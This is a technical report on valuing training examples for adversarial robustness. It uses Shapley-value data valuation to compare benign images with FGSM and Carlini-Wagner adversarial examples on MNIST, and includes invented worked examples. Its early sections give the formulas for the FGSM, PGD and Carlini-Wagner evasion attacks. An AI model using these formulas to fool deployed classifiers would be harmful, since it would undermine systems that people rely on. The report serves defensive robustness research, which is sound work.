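# Valuing training examples for adversarial robustness as attack methods change

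## Attacks, adversarial training and the value of a training example

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. A benign example is an input that no attack has altered. The most common defence, adversarial training, includes adversarial examples in the training data. Two fields help measure how much each training example contributes to accuracy under attack, and whether it remains valuable when the attacker changes method. Research on adversarial robustness supplies the attacks and the training procedures, and data valuation, whose main formula comes from cooperative game theory, supplies a way to measure the value of a single example.

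### Evasion attacks and norm limits

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input, not the trained model. NIST, the US standards institute, lists evasion alongside poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, and attacks on privacy. The attacker usually has "white-box" access, full knowledge of the model and its weights, and so can compute how the model's loss (its error score on an input) responds to each pixel. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends assuming this access because a defender cannot reasonably expect to keep the defence algorithm secret. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label.

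Some limit on the change is necessary, since otherwise the attacker could paint a 7 over a 3 and call the result an attack. Most work limits a norm of the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$, the difference between the altered and the original input. The two norms that matter most here are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$ lets the attacker change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 greyscale pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel in an MNIST image by 0.25 gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.25 and an $\ell_2$ size of 0.25 × 28 = 7. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 in both norms.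 An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.25 therefore allows only the first change, while an $\ell_2$ limit of 2 allows only the second.

Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly. But they argue that a precise limit makes it possible to define robustness and, in principle, compute it, and that a model that fails under a small norm limit will almost certainly also fail against a more realistic attacker.

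### FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner

The Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's weights and $y$ the correct label. The formula follows from treating the loss as a straight line near $x$, so that $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. If no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$, the best the attacker can do on that line is to move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The gain is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, and this sum tends to grow with the number of pixels, which is how many invisible changes can add up to a different label.

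The step is exactly the worst change the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows for logistic regression, a linear classifier, but only an approximation of it for a neural network. On MNIST, a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM raised to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$. At the same $\epsilon$, a maxout network (a kind of neural network) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

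Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and corrects the result each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, it clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the search from a random point inside the limit and took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.3$. For a handful of images, they repeated the search from 100,000 random starts. The runs ended at many different places but at nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This remains a conjecture, supported by evidence from two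 small-image datasets, but it helps explain why so many later experiments use PGD as their reference attack.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and push the loss up. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. In its $\ell_2$ form it minimises

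$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and the $Z_i$ are the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each label before it converts them to probabilities. The term $f$ stays positive as long as some other label outscores $t$, and it stops falling once $t$ leads by a margin of $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$ the attack settles just across the decision boundary, and a larger $\kappa$ forces a more confident mistake at the price of a larger change. (For the untargeted version, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defences, uses the margin by which the correct label leads its closest rival.)

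The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. They therefore used binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works. When they compared versions of the attack, they ran 20 rounds of this search with up to 10,000 gradient steps each, or up to 200,000 steps per image, compared with one for FGSM.

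FGSM is usually run under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, and Carlini-Wagner usually seeks the smallest $\ell_2$ change, so the two differ in perturbation type as well as in algorithm. An FGSM change with $\epsilon = 0.25$ can have an $\ell_2$ size of up to 7 on MNIST, while the best version of the Carlini-Wagner attack needed about 3.5 on average to reach a randomly chosen wrong label. If training on FGSM examples helps less against Carlini-Wagner than against FGSM, either difference could be the reason, and separating them requires an experiment that holds one fixed. Comparing FGSM with PGD under the same $\ell_\infty$ limit holds the perturbation type fixed.

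The label "CW" in a results table needs checking for the same reason. Carlini and Wagner also published $\ell_0$ and $\ell_\infty$ versions of their attack (the $\ell_0$ size counts the altered pixels). Mądry and colleagues got their "CW" results by running PGD on the logit-margin loss under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which changes the loss function but keeps the perturbation type the same.

### Robust accuracy and union accuracy

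Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack, with a stated limit on how much the attack can change each input. Without such a limit, the Carlini-Wagner attack found an adversarial example for every image in its original tests, so accuracy under an unlimited version mostly measures whether the search worked. Researchers therefore either set a limit or report the average size of change that the attack needed.

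Robust accuracy is also an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack, and sometimes a very loose one. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it 100% of the time. This is why Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence under test, and put very little weight on an evaluation without them.

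Union accuracy extends the measure to several attacks by counting an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in a stated set. An appendix to *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) shows how this differs from an average, using an MNIST model trained only on benign data. The model's accuracy was 99.4% on benign digits. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, it was 11.0% against PGD, 10.4% against Carlini-Wagner and 31.0% against a third method, but only 8.5% when the attacker could pick the best of the three for each image. So even within one perturbation type, the model classified some digits correctly under one attack but not another. Its accuracy was 12.4% against the $\ell_1$ attacks (where a perturbation's size is the sum of the absolute changes) and zero against the $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The average over the three types is 7.0%,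 while the union accuracy is zero.

Later work on several norms, such as *RAMP* (2024), uses union accuracy as its main measure. AutoAttack, a widely used test, applies a similar idea to attack algorithms rather than norms. *Adversarial training with informed data selection* (Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an ensemble of four attacks, two of them versions of PGD.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

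Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small after an attacker has done its worst to each input. Mądry and colleagues write this as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is training. In practice the two alternate. The procedure draws a batch of benign examples, runs PGD on each of them against the current weights, updates the weights on the altered batch, and moves to the next batch. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, says that such an update heads in the right direction if the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for the networks in question,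 and the case for the procedure is mostly that the adversarial loss does fall during training.

The formula specifies a set of allowed changes, $\mathcal{S}$, but no attack algorithm. If the inner maximum were computed exactly, the choice of algorithm would not matter, and a model with low loss would resist every attack that stays inside $\mathcal{S}$. Real attacks only approximate the maximum, so the choice matters in practice, and training on a weak attack such as FGSM can leave a model vulnerable to PGD. The formula gives no guarantee against perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$.

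Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of benign and FGSM loss, and their maxout network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two control networks, trained with random noise within the same limit, still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples. The noisy inputs were as far from the originals as the FGSM inputs, or nearly as far, but training on them gave almost no protection against the attack, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on benign inputs. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Training on benign images alone gave 95.2% accuracy on benign images, while adversarial training gave 87.3% on benign images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

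One can either run an attack once against a finished model and store the resulting adversarial examples as a fixed dataset, or regenerate the examples against the current weights throughout training. Both of these groups regenerated them, as do Mendonça and colleagues, whose batches are half benign and half freshly attacked.

The difference matters because an adversarial example is made to fool a particular model. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 7-step PGD reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 50.0% when it attacked that network directly. When the same attack targeted a copy trained only on benign images, the adversarially trained network scored 86.0% on the resulting examples, barely below its benign accuracy. A stored example can therefore lose most of its effect once the model's weights have changed from those it was made for. However, stored examples suit data valuation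 better than examples that training replaces at every step, because data valuation assigns numbers to the items on a fixed list.

### Putting a value on one example

Data valuation starts from a utility function $U(S)$, the score of a model trained on a subset $S$ of the training data. The score is a measure such as accuracy or negative loss on a set of test inputs. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, stress that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data, so no example has a universal value.

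The simplest measure is the leave-one-out value, $U(D) - U(D \setminus \{i\})$, which is the drop in utility when example $i$ is removed from the full dataset $D$. It undervalues examples that can replace each other. In an invented example, a training set holds one benign example $b$ and two nearly identical adversarial examples $a$ and $a'$. The benign example alone gives a utility of 0.5, either or both of the adversarial examples without $b$ give 0.2, and $b$ with at least one of them gives 0.8. Both $a$ and $a'$ have a leave-one-out value of zero, because removing one leaves the other in place, but removing both would lower the utility by 0.3.

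The Shapley value avoids this by looking at every subset that an example could join. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, give it for $N$ examples as

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{N \binom{N-1}{|S|}} \big[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\big].$$

Equivalently, the value of example $i$ is the change in utility when it is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the training examples one at a time. The three examples above can be added in six orders. Example $a$ adds 0.3 in one of them, 0.2 in two and nothing in the other three, so its value is about 0.117. Its twin has the same value, $b$ has about 0.567, and the three values sum to 0.8.

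That sum is no accident. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets the following conditions together, with $U(\emptyset)$ set to zero:

- The values of all examples sum to the utility of the whole dataset (Jia and colleagues call this group rationality).
- Two examples that make the same contribution to every subset get the same value, and an example that never changes the utility gets zero.
- Values add across utilities: an example's value under $U + V$ is its value under $U$ plus its value under $V$.

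Because total test loss is a sum over test inputs, the third condition implies that a training example's value for the whole test set is the sum of its values for each test input, as Ghorbani and Zou point out.

Exact computation is infeasible because it requires a model trained on every subset of the data. For $N$ examples that is $2^N$ models (*KAIROS*, 2025), or more than a million for 20 examples, so practical methods estimate the value instead. Ghorbani and Zou sample random orderings of the examples and stop partway through each one when further examples no longer change the score. Jia and colleagues prove that a method based on group testing needs on the order of $N(\log N)^2$ model evaluations, compared with $N^2 \log N$ for plain sampling of orderings.

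An influence function saves compute by estimating, without retraining, how the weights would shift if one example $z$ were added to a training set of $m$ examples. The estimate is $-\frac{1}{m}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its error has no guaranteed bound. The version that needs the least compute considers only removing an example from the full dataset, so it approximates leave-one-out and has the same problem with near-duplicates. Randomness in training also adds noise to all of these values. *f-INE* (2025) cites work by Wang and Jia in which this randomness made rankings of examples highly inconsistent.

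Valuing an adversarial training example requires first choosing the test inputs for the utility function, and that choice can change the value even when the training data and the model stay the same. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, computed Shapley values for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by the training examples closest to it, and then added random noise to the held-out inputs only. On both synthetic data and real data such as credit-card records, the training examples' values shrank towards zero, and fewer of them stayed positive. Random noise is a much milder disturbance than an attack, and a nearest-neighbour classifier is very different from a deep network, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But attackers alter test inputs purposefully rather than at random, and Jia and colleagues found that the average values of benign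 and adversarial MNIST examples changed with the share of attacked inputs in the test set.

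## How value depends on the mix of test attacks: what can be proved

If the utility is an average over test inputs, the Shapley value of each training example changes linearly with the share of attacked inputs in the test set. This follows from the additivity of the Shapley value and requires no assumptions about the model or the attack.

### A straight line between two valuations

Suppose every test input exists in a benign and an attacked version, and a share $p$ of the inputs appear in the attacked version. Let $U_0(S)$ be the average score of a model trained on $S$ over the benign versions, and $U_1(S)$ its average score over the attacked ones. On the mixed test the utility is

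$$U_p(S) = (1-p)\,U_0(S) + p\,U_1(S).$$

Shapley values add across utilities, and multiplying a utility by a constant multiplies every value by the same constant. If example $i$ is worth $s_i^0$ on the benign test and $s_i^1$ on the fully attacked test, then on the mixed test it is worth

$$s_i(p) = (1-p)\,s_i^0 + p\,s_i^1.$$

*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) states this formula for any utility that mixes two criteria, such as the helpfulness and harmlessness of a language model. The application to attacked test inputs and the worked numbers below are original to this report.

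The training data and the learning algorithm must stay the same as $p$ changes. The attack can run once, with its results stored, or run again against every model, since $U_1(S)$ is a single number for each subset either way. If a random draw decides which inputs get attacked, the values from one draw will scatter around the line. Otherwise, two valuations, one at each end of the range of $p$, determine the values at every $p$ in between. A measured curve, such as those Jia and colleagues plotted for MNIST, can then bend only because of estimation error or because something besides $p$ changed.

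Additivity implies that the lines of two training examples cross at most once, unless they coincide, so a ranking that has reversed between two examples as $p$ rises never reverses back. Additivity does not determine whether a line slopes up or down. Jia and colleagues expected adversarial training examples to gain value as the test became more adversarial. This is plausible, but it holds only if $s_i^1$ exceeds $s_i^0$, which has to be tested by experiment.

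When a test includes several attacks, a training example's value is the average of its values under each attack, weighted by how often that attack occurs. Tamine and colleagues describe this geometrically, with each training example as a point whose coordinates are its values under the separate criteria (here, the attacks). The weights form a direction, and ranking the examples means sorting them by how far their points lie along it.

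### An invented example with two training sets

Suppose a developer has a benign training set B and a set A of FGSM examples, and treats each set as a single player. The table gives invented accuracies in percentage points, and a model with no training data scores zero.

| Test inputs | B alone | A alone | Both | Value of B | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 90 | 70 | 92 | 56 | 36 |
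| FGSM | 10 | 80 | 82 | 6 | 76 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 10 | 50 | 55 | 7.5 | 47.5 |

With two players there are only two orders. On the benign test, A adds 70 points when it comes first and 2 when it comes after B, so its value is the average, 36.

When a share $p$ of the test inputs are FGSM attacks, B's value is $56 - 50p$ and A's is $36 + 40p$, so A overtakes B at $p = 0.22$. If the attacked inputs come from Carlini-Wagner instead, the values are $56 - 48.5p$ and $36 + 11.5p$, and A overtakes B at $p = 0.33$. With two players, the difference between their values equals the difference in accuracy between a model trained only on A and one trained only on B, so A overtakes B at the mix where the two models would be equally accurate.

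A is worth 28.5 points more against FGSM, the attack used to make it, than against Carlini-Wagner. In a mixed test, A's value on benign inputs is the same under either attack, so the difference is $28.5p$, or less than 3 points when a tenth of the inputs are attacked. Some of this difference may arise because Carlini-Wagner is harder for any model, rather than because A was made with the same attack as the FGSM test. With both sets in training, the total value to divide between them is only 55 points under Carlini-Wagner, compared with 82 under FGSM. A's share of the total is 93% under FGSM and 86% under Carlini-Wagner, a much smaller gap. Separating the two explanations would require making another training set with Carlini-Wagner and valuing it on both tests.

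A set's share of the total value does not change linearly with the test mix, because it is a ratio. A holds 39% of the value on the benign test and 86% on the Carlini-Wagner test, but 57% on an even mix of the two, below the midpoint of 63%. Rescaled leave-one-out values are also nonlinear. Jia and colleagues prove that additivity generally fails when leave-one-out differences are multiplied by a constant so that they sum to the full utility. In the example, this method gives B 84.3 and A 7.7 on the benign test, and B 2.2 and A 79.8 on the FGSM test. Averaging these results gives B 43.3 and A 43.7, which suggests that the two sets are almost equally valuable on an even mix. Applying the method directly to that mix gives B 21.3 and A 65.7.

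The choice of $p$ is a judgement about future attackers, and a modest change in it can reverse a ranking. Under FGSM, B is worth 51 and A is worth 40 at $p = 0.1$, but B is worth 36 and A is worth 52 at $p = 0.4$. Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue more generally in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that small, defensible changes to a utility function can shift values substantially, and that participants can easily exploit this ambiguity to move value from some examples to others. Someone paid for supplying adversarial examples would have an incentive to favour a high $p$.

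### Worst-case tests need their own valuation

The straight-line relation between value and attack mix has not been proved for scores that are not averages over test inputs. One such score is F1, a ratio that combines a classifier's precision and recall. Tamine and colleagues computed Shapley values for several public datasets under both accuracy and F1, then compared the two rankings using the Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was 0.95 on a breast-cancer dataset, but −0.19 on Titanic passenger data and −0.47 on credit data. The experiments involved no attacks, so changing the score alone reversed much of the ranking on the last two datasets.

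Union accuracy fails differently because it is an average over test inputs but not over attacks. Suppose that in the invented example, the share of inputs classified correctly in all three versions (benign, FGSM and Carlini-Wagner) is 8% for B alone, 45% for A alone and 52% for both. Each share is slightly below the lowest of the separate accuracies, as happens when some images are classified correctly under one attack but not another. The Shapley formula then gives B a value of 7.5 and A a value of 44.5.

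No weighted average of the three earlier results yields that pair. The values for any test sum to the accuracy of the model trained on both sets, so the earlier pairs sum to 92, 82 and 55. Any weighted average of them therefore sums to at least 55, but the union values sum to 52. The same argument applies whenever the model trained on all the data has lower accuracy under the union of attacks than under each attack separately.

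The separate valuations don't include information about how the errors overlap. For two attacks, a model's union accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right under both, equals the sum of its two robust accuracies minus the share it gets right under at least one. Two models with the same pair of robust accuracies can differ in that last share, and therefore in union accuracy.

An attacker who had to use one attack for the whole test set could do no better than Carlini-Wagner against any of the three models, so A would keep its value of 47.5. The further drop to 44.5 comes entirely from letting the attacker choose an attack for each image. A developer concerned about an attacker who can do this has to recompute the Shapley values using union accuracy, but doesn't have to train more models. If the developer has kept each subset model's results for every image under every attack, they can calculate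 the union accuracies from those records. Additivity also applies to the union values, so on a test that is half benign accuracy and half union accuracy, A is worth 40.25, the average of 36 and 44.5.

### Sharing credit between an adversarial example and its parent

The Shapley formula does not account for the relationship between an adversarial example and its parent, the benign image that the attack altered. It averages over orders of adding examples to the training set, including some in which the adversarial example comes before its parent.

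*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the extreme case, in which the whole dataset is copied exactly. For a learner that minimises average loss, the copies do not change the final model, but they receive half the total value because a copy and its original make identical contributions to any subset that contains neither. An FGSM example with a tiny $\epsilon$ is almost an exact copy. In the invented example, adding A to B raises benign accuracy by only 2 points, yet A gets 36 of the 92 points on the benign test, mostly for the accuracy it would have achieved without B.

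Asymmetric Data Shapley restricts the orders. It divides the data into ordered groups, puts every member of an earlier group before every member of a later one, and averages only over the orders within each group. With the benign set B first and the adversarial set A second, an adversarial example $i$ is worth

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{S \subseteq A \setminus \{i\}} \binom{|A|-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[U(B \cup S \cup \{i\}) - U(B \cup S)\big].$$

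Each benign example gets the value it would have if the adversarial ones did not exist, and the adversarial examples together get exactly what they add to the benign set. The rule gives up symmetry between groups but keeps linearity, so the values still move along straight lines as $p$ changes. The lines have different ends, however:

| Test inputs | Symmetric value of B | Symmetric value of A | Ordered value of B | Ordered value of A |
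|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 56 | 36 | 90 | 2 |
| FGSM | 6 | 76 | 10 | 72 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 7.5 | 47.5 | 10 | 45 |
| Union | 7.5 | 44.5 | 8 | 44 |

A now overtakes B at $p = 0.59$ rather than 0.22 under FGSM, and at 0.72 rather than 0.33 under Carlini-Wagner, although the accuracies are unchanged. The share of attacked inputs above which adversarial data become worth more than benign data therefore depends heavily on how the valuation treats the data's origin.

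Ordering can raise or lower the value of derived data. In the earlier example with one benign example and two near-identical adversarial ones, the adversarial examples are worth about 0.117 each under the symmetric formula and 0.15 each when the benign example comes first, because they add more to the benign example than they achieve alone. In *Rethinking Data Value*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found errors in both directions across 100 synthetic classification datasets. When they added one set of exact copies and then another, the symmetric formula cut the originals' value to a half and then a third, while the ordered rule left it unchanged. When they added new examples of an under-represented class, the model improved, but the symmetric formula gave those examples almost no value.

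In the 2024 experiments, Zheng and colleagues also expanded the MNIST image dataset with rotated, rescaled and shifted digits and trained a nearest-neighbour classifier. Removing the expanded examples with the lowest ordered values improved accuracy more than removing those with the lowest symmetric or leave-one-out values. This is only indirect evidence about adversarial examples, because rotations are not attacks.

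Putting all the benign data first is reasonable if the attack ran against a model trained on the whole benign set, because every adversarial example then depends on every benign one. If the attack ran against an outside model, each adversarial example depends only on the benign example it was made from, its parent, so the group order is stricter than necessary. With two parents and one child each, six of the 24 possible orders place each parent before its own child, but only four place both parents first.

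Order also matters in adversarial training that regenerates its examples, because each batch depends on the weights that earlier batches produced. Zheng and colleagues (2025) give an example in which one bundle of data adds 5 units of utility at the start of training and an identical bundle adds 1 unit later. If the later bundle would also have added 5 at the start, the symmetric formula credits each with 3. The ordered rule credits the first with 5 and the second with 1.

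The symmetric formula still has some merit when the choice is between kinds of data. Mądry and colleagues updated their network on altered batches alone, so a developer can train a model on A without B, even if making A required the images in B. The ordered rule suits a developer who already has the benign data and wants to know what an attack-generated supplement would add.

### Do the differences vanish for stable learners?

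Jia and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to make the whole comparison unimportant for large datasets. A learning algorithm is uniformly stable if removing any one training example changes the loss on any input by at most a small amount, here $C/|S|$ for a training set of size $|S|$. With the utility defined as a constant minus the average test loss, and the loss bounded, any two training examples satisfy

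$$|s_i - s_j| \le 2C\,\frac{1 + \log(N-1)}{N-1}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the difference between two examples' Shapley values is an average, over subsets $S$ containing neither example, of the change in utility from swapping one for the other. A swap is one removal and one addition, so stability limits the change to $2C/(|S|+1)$. Averaging this bound over subset sizes from 0 to $N-2$ produces the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$, which grows like $\log N$.

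Attacked test inputs fit this theorem if they are fixed in advance, because stability covers every input. They also fit if the test uses the exact worst perturbation for each model, since the maximum of a loss cannot move further than the loss itself does. A weak attack that runs afresh against each model is another matter. A slight change in the weights can flip the sign of a gradient and send FGSM to a different input with a quite different loss. (For logistic regression, where FGSM finds the exact maximum, the difficulty disappears.)

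The theorem proves that the differences go to zero, but the values go to zero too. If the total utility is at most 1, the mean value is at most $1/N$, which shrinks faster than the bound on the differences. With $N = 1000$ and $C = 1$, the bound is about 0.016 and the mean is at most 0.001, so the theorem allows a gap of 16 times the average value between a benign and an adversarial example. With a million examples, it allows a gap of almost 30 times the average.

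A simple original example shows that large relative gaps occur, which an upper bound alone does not prove. Suppose half the training examples are useful and half are useless, and a model's utility is the number of useful examples in its training set divided by $N$. Removing one example changes the utility by at most $1/N$, so the stability condition holds with $C = 1$. Each useful example is worth $1/N$, and each useless one is worth zero. This difference vanishes as the dataset grows, but the useful half holds all the value at every dataset size.

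Jia and colleagues use the theorem to justify giving every example an equal share when the learner is stable enough. The guarantee is weak relative to the size of the values. For 1000 examples and $C = 1$, it limits the total error of the equal division (the $\ell_2$ norm over all examples) to about 1.0, while the equal values themselves have a norm of at most 0.03. Like the theorem, their experiment with ridge regression on diabetes data concerns absolute spread, and it supports the theorem's direction. Stronger regularisation, which makes the learner more stable, reduced the variance of the values until the model no longer fitted the data well, and then the variance rose again.

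A later analysis suggests that the logarithm is not just slack in the proof. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, keep one contributor's dataset fixed and let the number of contributors $I$ grow. Under their assumptions, the contributor's value approaches

$$\frac{n_i\,c_i}{\bar{n}} \cdot \frac{1}{I}\Big(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{I-1}\Big),$$

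where $n_i$ is the size of the dataset, $\bar{n}$ the average size, and $c_i$ measures how much the utility would change if the pooled data shifted slightly towards this contributor's. Adding a dataset to $k$ others shifts the pool by roughly $1/k$, and averaging over $k$ gives the same sum as in the 2019 proof. Unless $c_i$ is zero, the value is of order $(\log I)/I$, the same order as the bound on differences.

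Individual values can be of order $(\log I)/I$ while their mean is only of order $1/I$, because some are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. This happens because $c_i$ measures a deviation from the population average, so its average across the population, weighted by dataset size, is zero. In this setting, the differences between contributors' values grow relative to the mean as $I$ increases. The analysis requires independent contributors and a utility that depends smoothly on an average of the data's features. Tamine and colleagues say that it does not cover utilities that come from complex training procedures, which would include adversarial training of a deep network.

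An estimate whose absolute error goes to zero can still be badly wrong about which examples are worth more, because the true values are also going to zero. For plain sampling of random orders, the 2026 guarantee of small relative error requires the number of orders to grow faster than $I^2/(\log I)^2$, which is about 21,000 for 1000 contributors. This requirement comes from a worst-case estimate of the variance. In a synthetic test with up to 3500 contributors, Tamine and colleagues found that the method's error fell faster than the theory predicts.

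## Experiments that assign values to benign and adversarial examples

Jia and colleagues used MNIST to test whether adversarial training examples gain value as the share of attacked test inputs grows. They built two training sets, one with benign digits and FGSM examples and the other with benign digits and Carlini-Wagner examples. The utility was the negative loss of a logistic regression on test sets that mixed benign and attacked digits in different proportions. They tested each training set against both attacks.

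As the test set became more adversarial, the average value of adversarial training examples rose and that of benign examples fell. Adversarial examples were also more valuable when the same algorithm had generated both them and the attacked test digits.

### What the MNIST experiment supports

The two opposite slopes are not fully independent, because the values of all the training examples sum to the utility of the model trained on the full dataset. That utility falls as attacks make the test harder, so if the adversarial examples' total value rises, the benign examples' total must fall. The informative result is therefore the rise in the adversarial examples' total.

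Using negative loss also affects how far benign values can fall. An untrained two-class logistic regression, with all its weights at zero, gives each label a probability of one half, so its loss is about 0.69 on every input. Any misclassified input has a higher loss than that. The regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to separate 3s from 7s misclassified 99% of FGSM examples, so its loss on a fully attacked test would almost certainly exceed that of the untrained model. If the untrained model scores zero, benign data on their own have negative utility. Accuracy can't produce this result if a model with no training data scores zero, because accuracy is never negative.

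The advantage from matching the attack is harder to explain by a difference in difficulty between the two test attacks. Such a difference would push the values of FGSM and Carlini-Wagner training examples in the same direction. If it made FGSM examples worth less on a Carlini-Wagner test than on an FGSM test, it should make Carlini-Wagner examples worth less there too. Jia and colleagues, however, state the matching result for adversarial examples in general, without exempting either attack.

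The paper's text and supplement do not give the number of training or test digits, the FGSM limit $\epsilon$, the version and settings of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the model that the attacks targeted, or the method used to estimate the Shapley values. The text also does not quantify the advantage from matching. The most important omission is the attacked model, because examples made against the logistic regression exploit its weights, while examples made against a neural network might have little effect on a linear model.

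Each value is also an average over all the benign or all the adversarial examples. In a separate sample of 1000 MNIST training images, Jia and colleagues found that most Shapley values were close to the mean and only a few were large. An adversarial average could rise because every adversarial example gained a little or because a few gained a lot, and a developer choosing which examples to keep would need to know which had happened.

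A third kind of training example, with random noise as large as the attack, would have been a useful control. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues valued a set of MNIST training images that was half normal and half noisy. Values fell as the noise grew, but the test images were all normal, so the result does not show how much noisy training images are worth when the test images are attacked. Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with noise-trained networks suggest that noisy training images are worth very little in that case.

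### Why matching matters for a linear model

For a two-class linear model, it is possible to work out what the difference in perturbation type between the two attacks does. Let the model's score be $w \cdot x + b$, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and a positive score meaning label 1. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the input is a negative multiple of $y\,w$, so FGSM changes the input by

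$$\delta_F = -y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w).$$

The smallest $\ell_2$ change that reaches the decision boundary runs straight at it, along $w$ itself. For a correctly classified input, it is

$$\delta_C = -y\,\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

A Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ should find this change, or one slightly longer. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{w \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)}{\|w\|_2\,\|\mathrm{sign}(w)\|_2} = \frac{\|w\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|w\|_2},$$

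where $d$ is the number of pixels and no weight is exactly zero. If the weights look like independent draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the average absolute weight is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation, and the cosine is about 0.80.

An FGSM change is therefore about 80% as effective as the best change of the same $\ell_2$ length. If an MNIST digit lies at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.5 from the boundary, FGSM needs a change of length 1.5/0.80, or about 1.88, to reach it. That is a shift of 0.067 in each of the 784 pixels.

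The cosine depends on how evenly the model spreads its weights. It is 1 if all the weights have the same absolute size, 0.40 if a quarter of the pixels have Gaussian weights and the rest have weights near zero, and close to 1/28 if one pixel's weight dominates. Actual MNIST weights may be far from Gaussian, because the pixels at the edge of the image are almost always black and provide little information.

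Suppose an attacker has made FGSM and Carlini-Wagner examples against a model with weights $v$, and a developer trains a new model on the stored FGSM examples. A training input shifted by $-y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(v)$ but still labelled $y$ teaches the new model to respond less to changes along $\mathrm{sign}(v)$. A Carlini-Wagner test input made from the same $v$ is shifted along $v$, which has a component of 0.80 along $\mathrm{sign}(v)$ and a component of 0.60 at right angles to it. Reducing the response to the first component gives the new model some protection against this input, but the protection would be incomplete even if training removed that response entirely, because the FGSM examples teach the model nothing about the second component.

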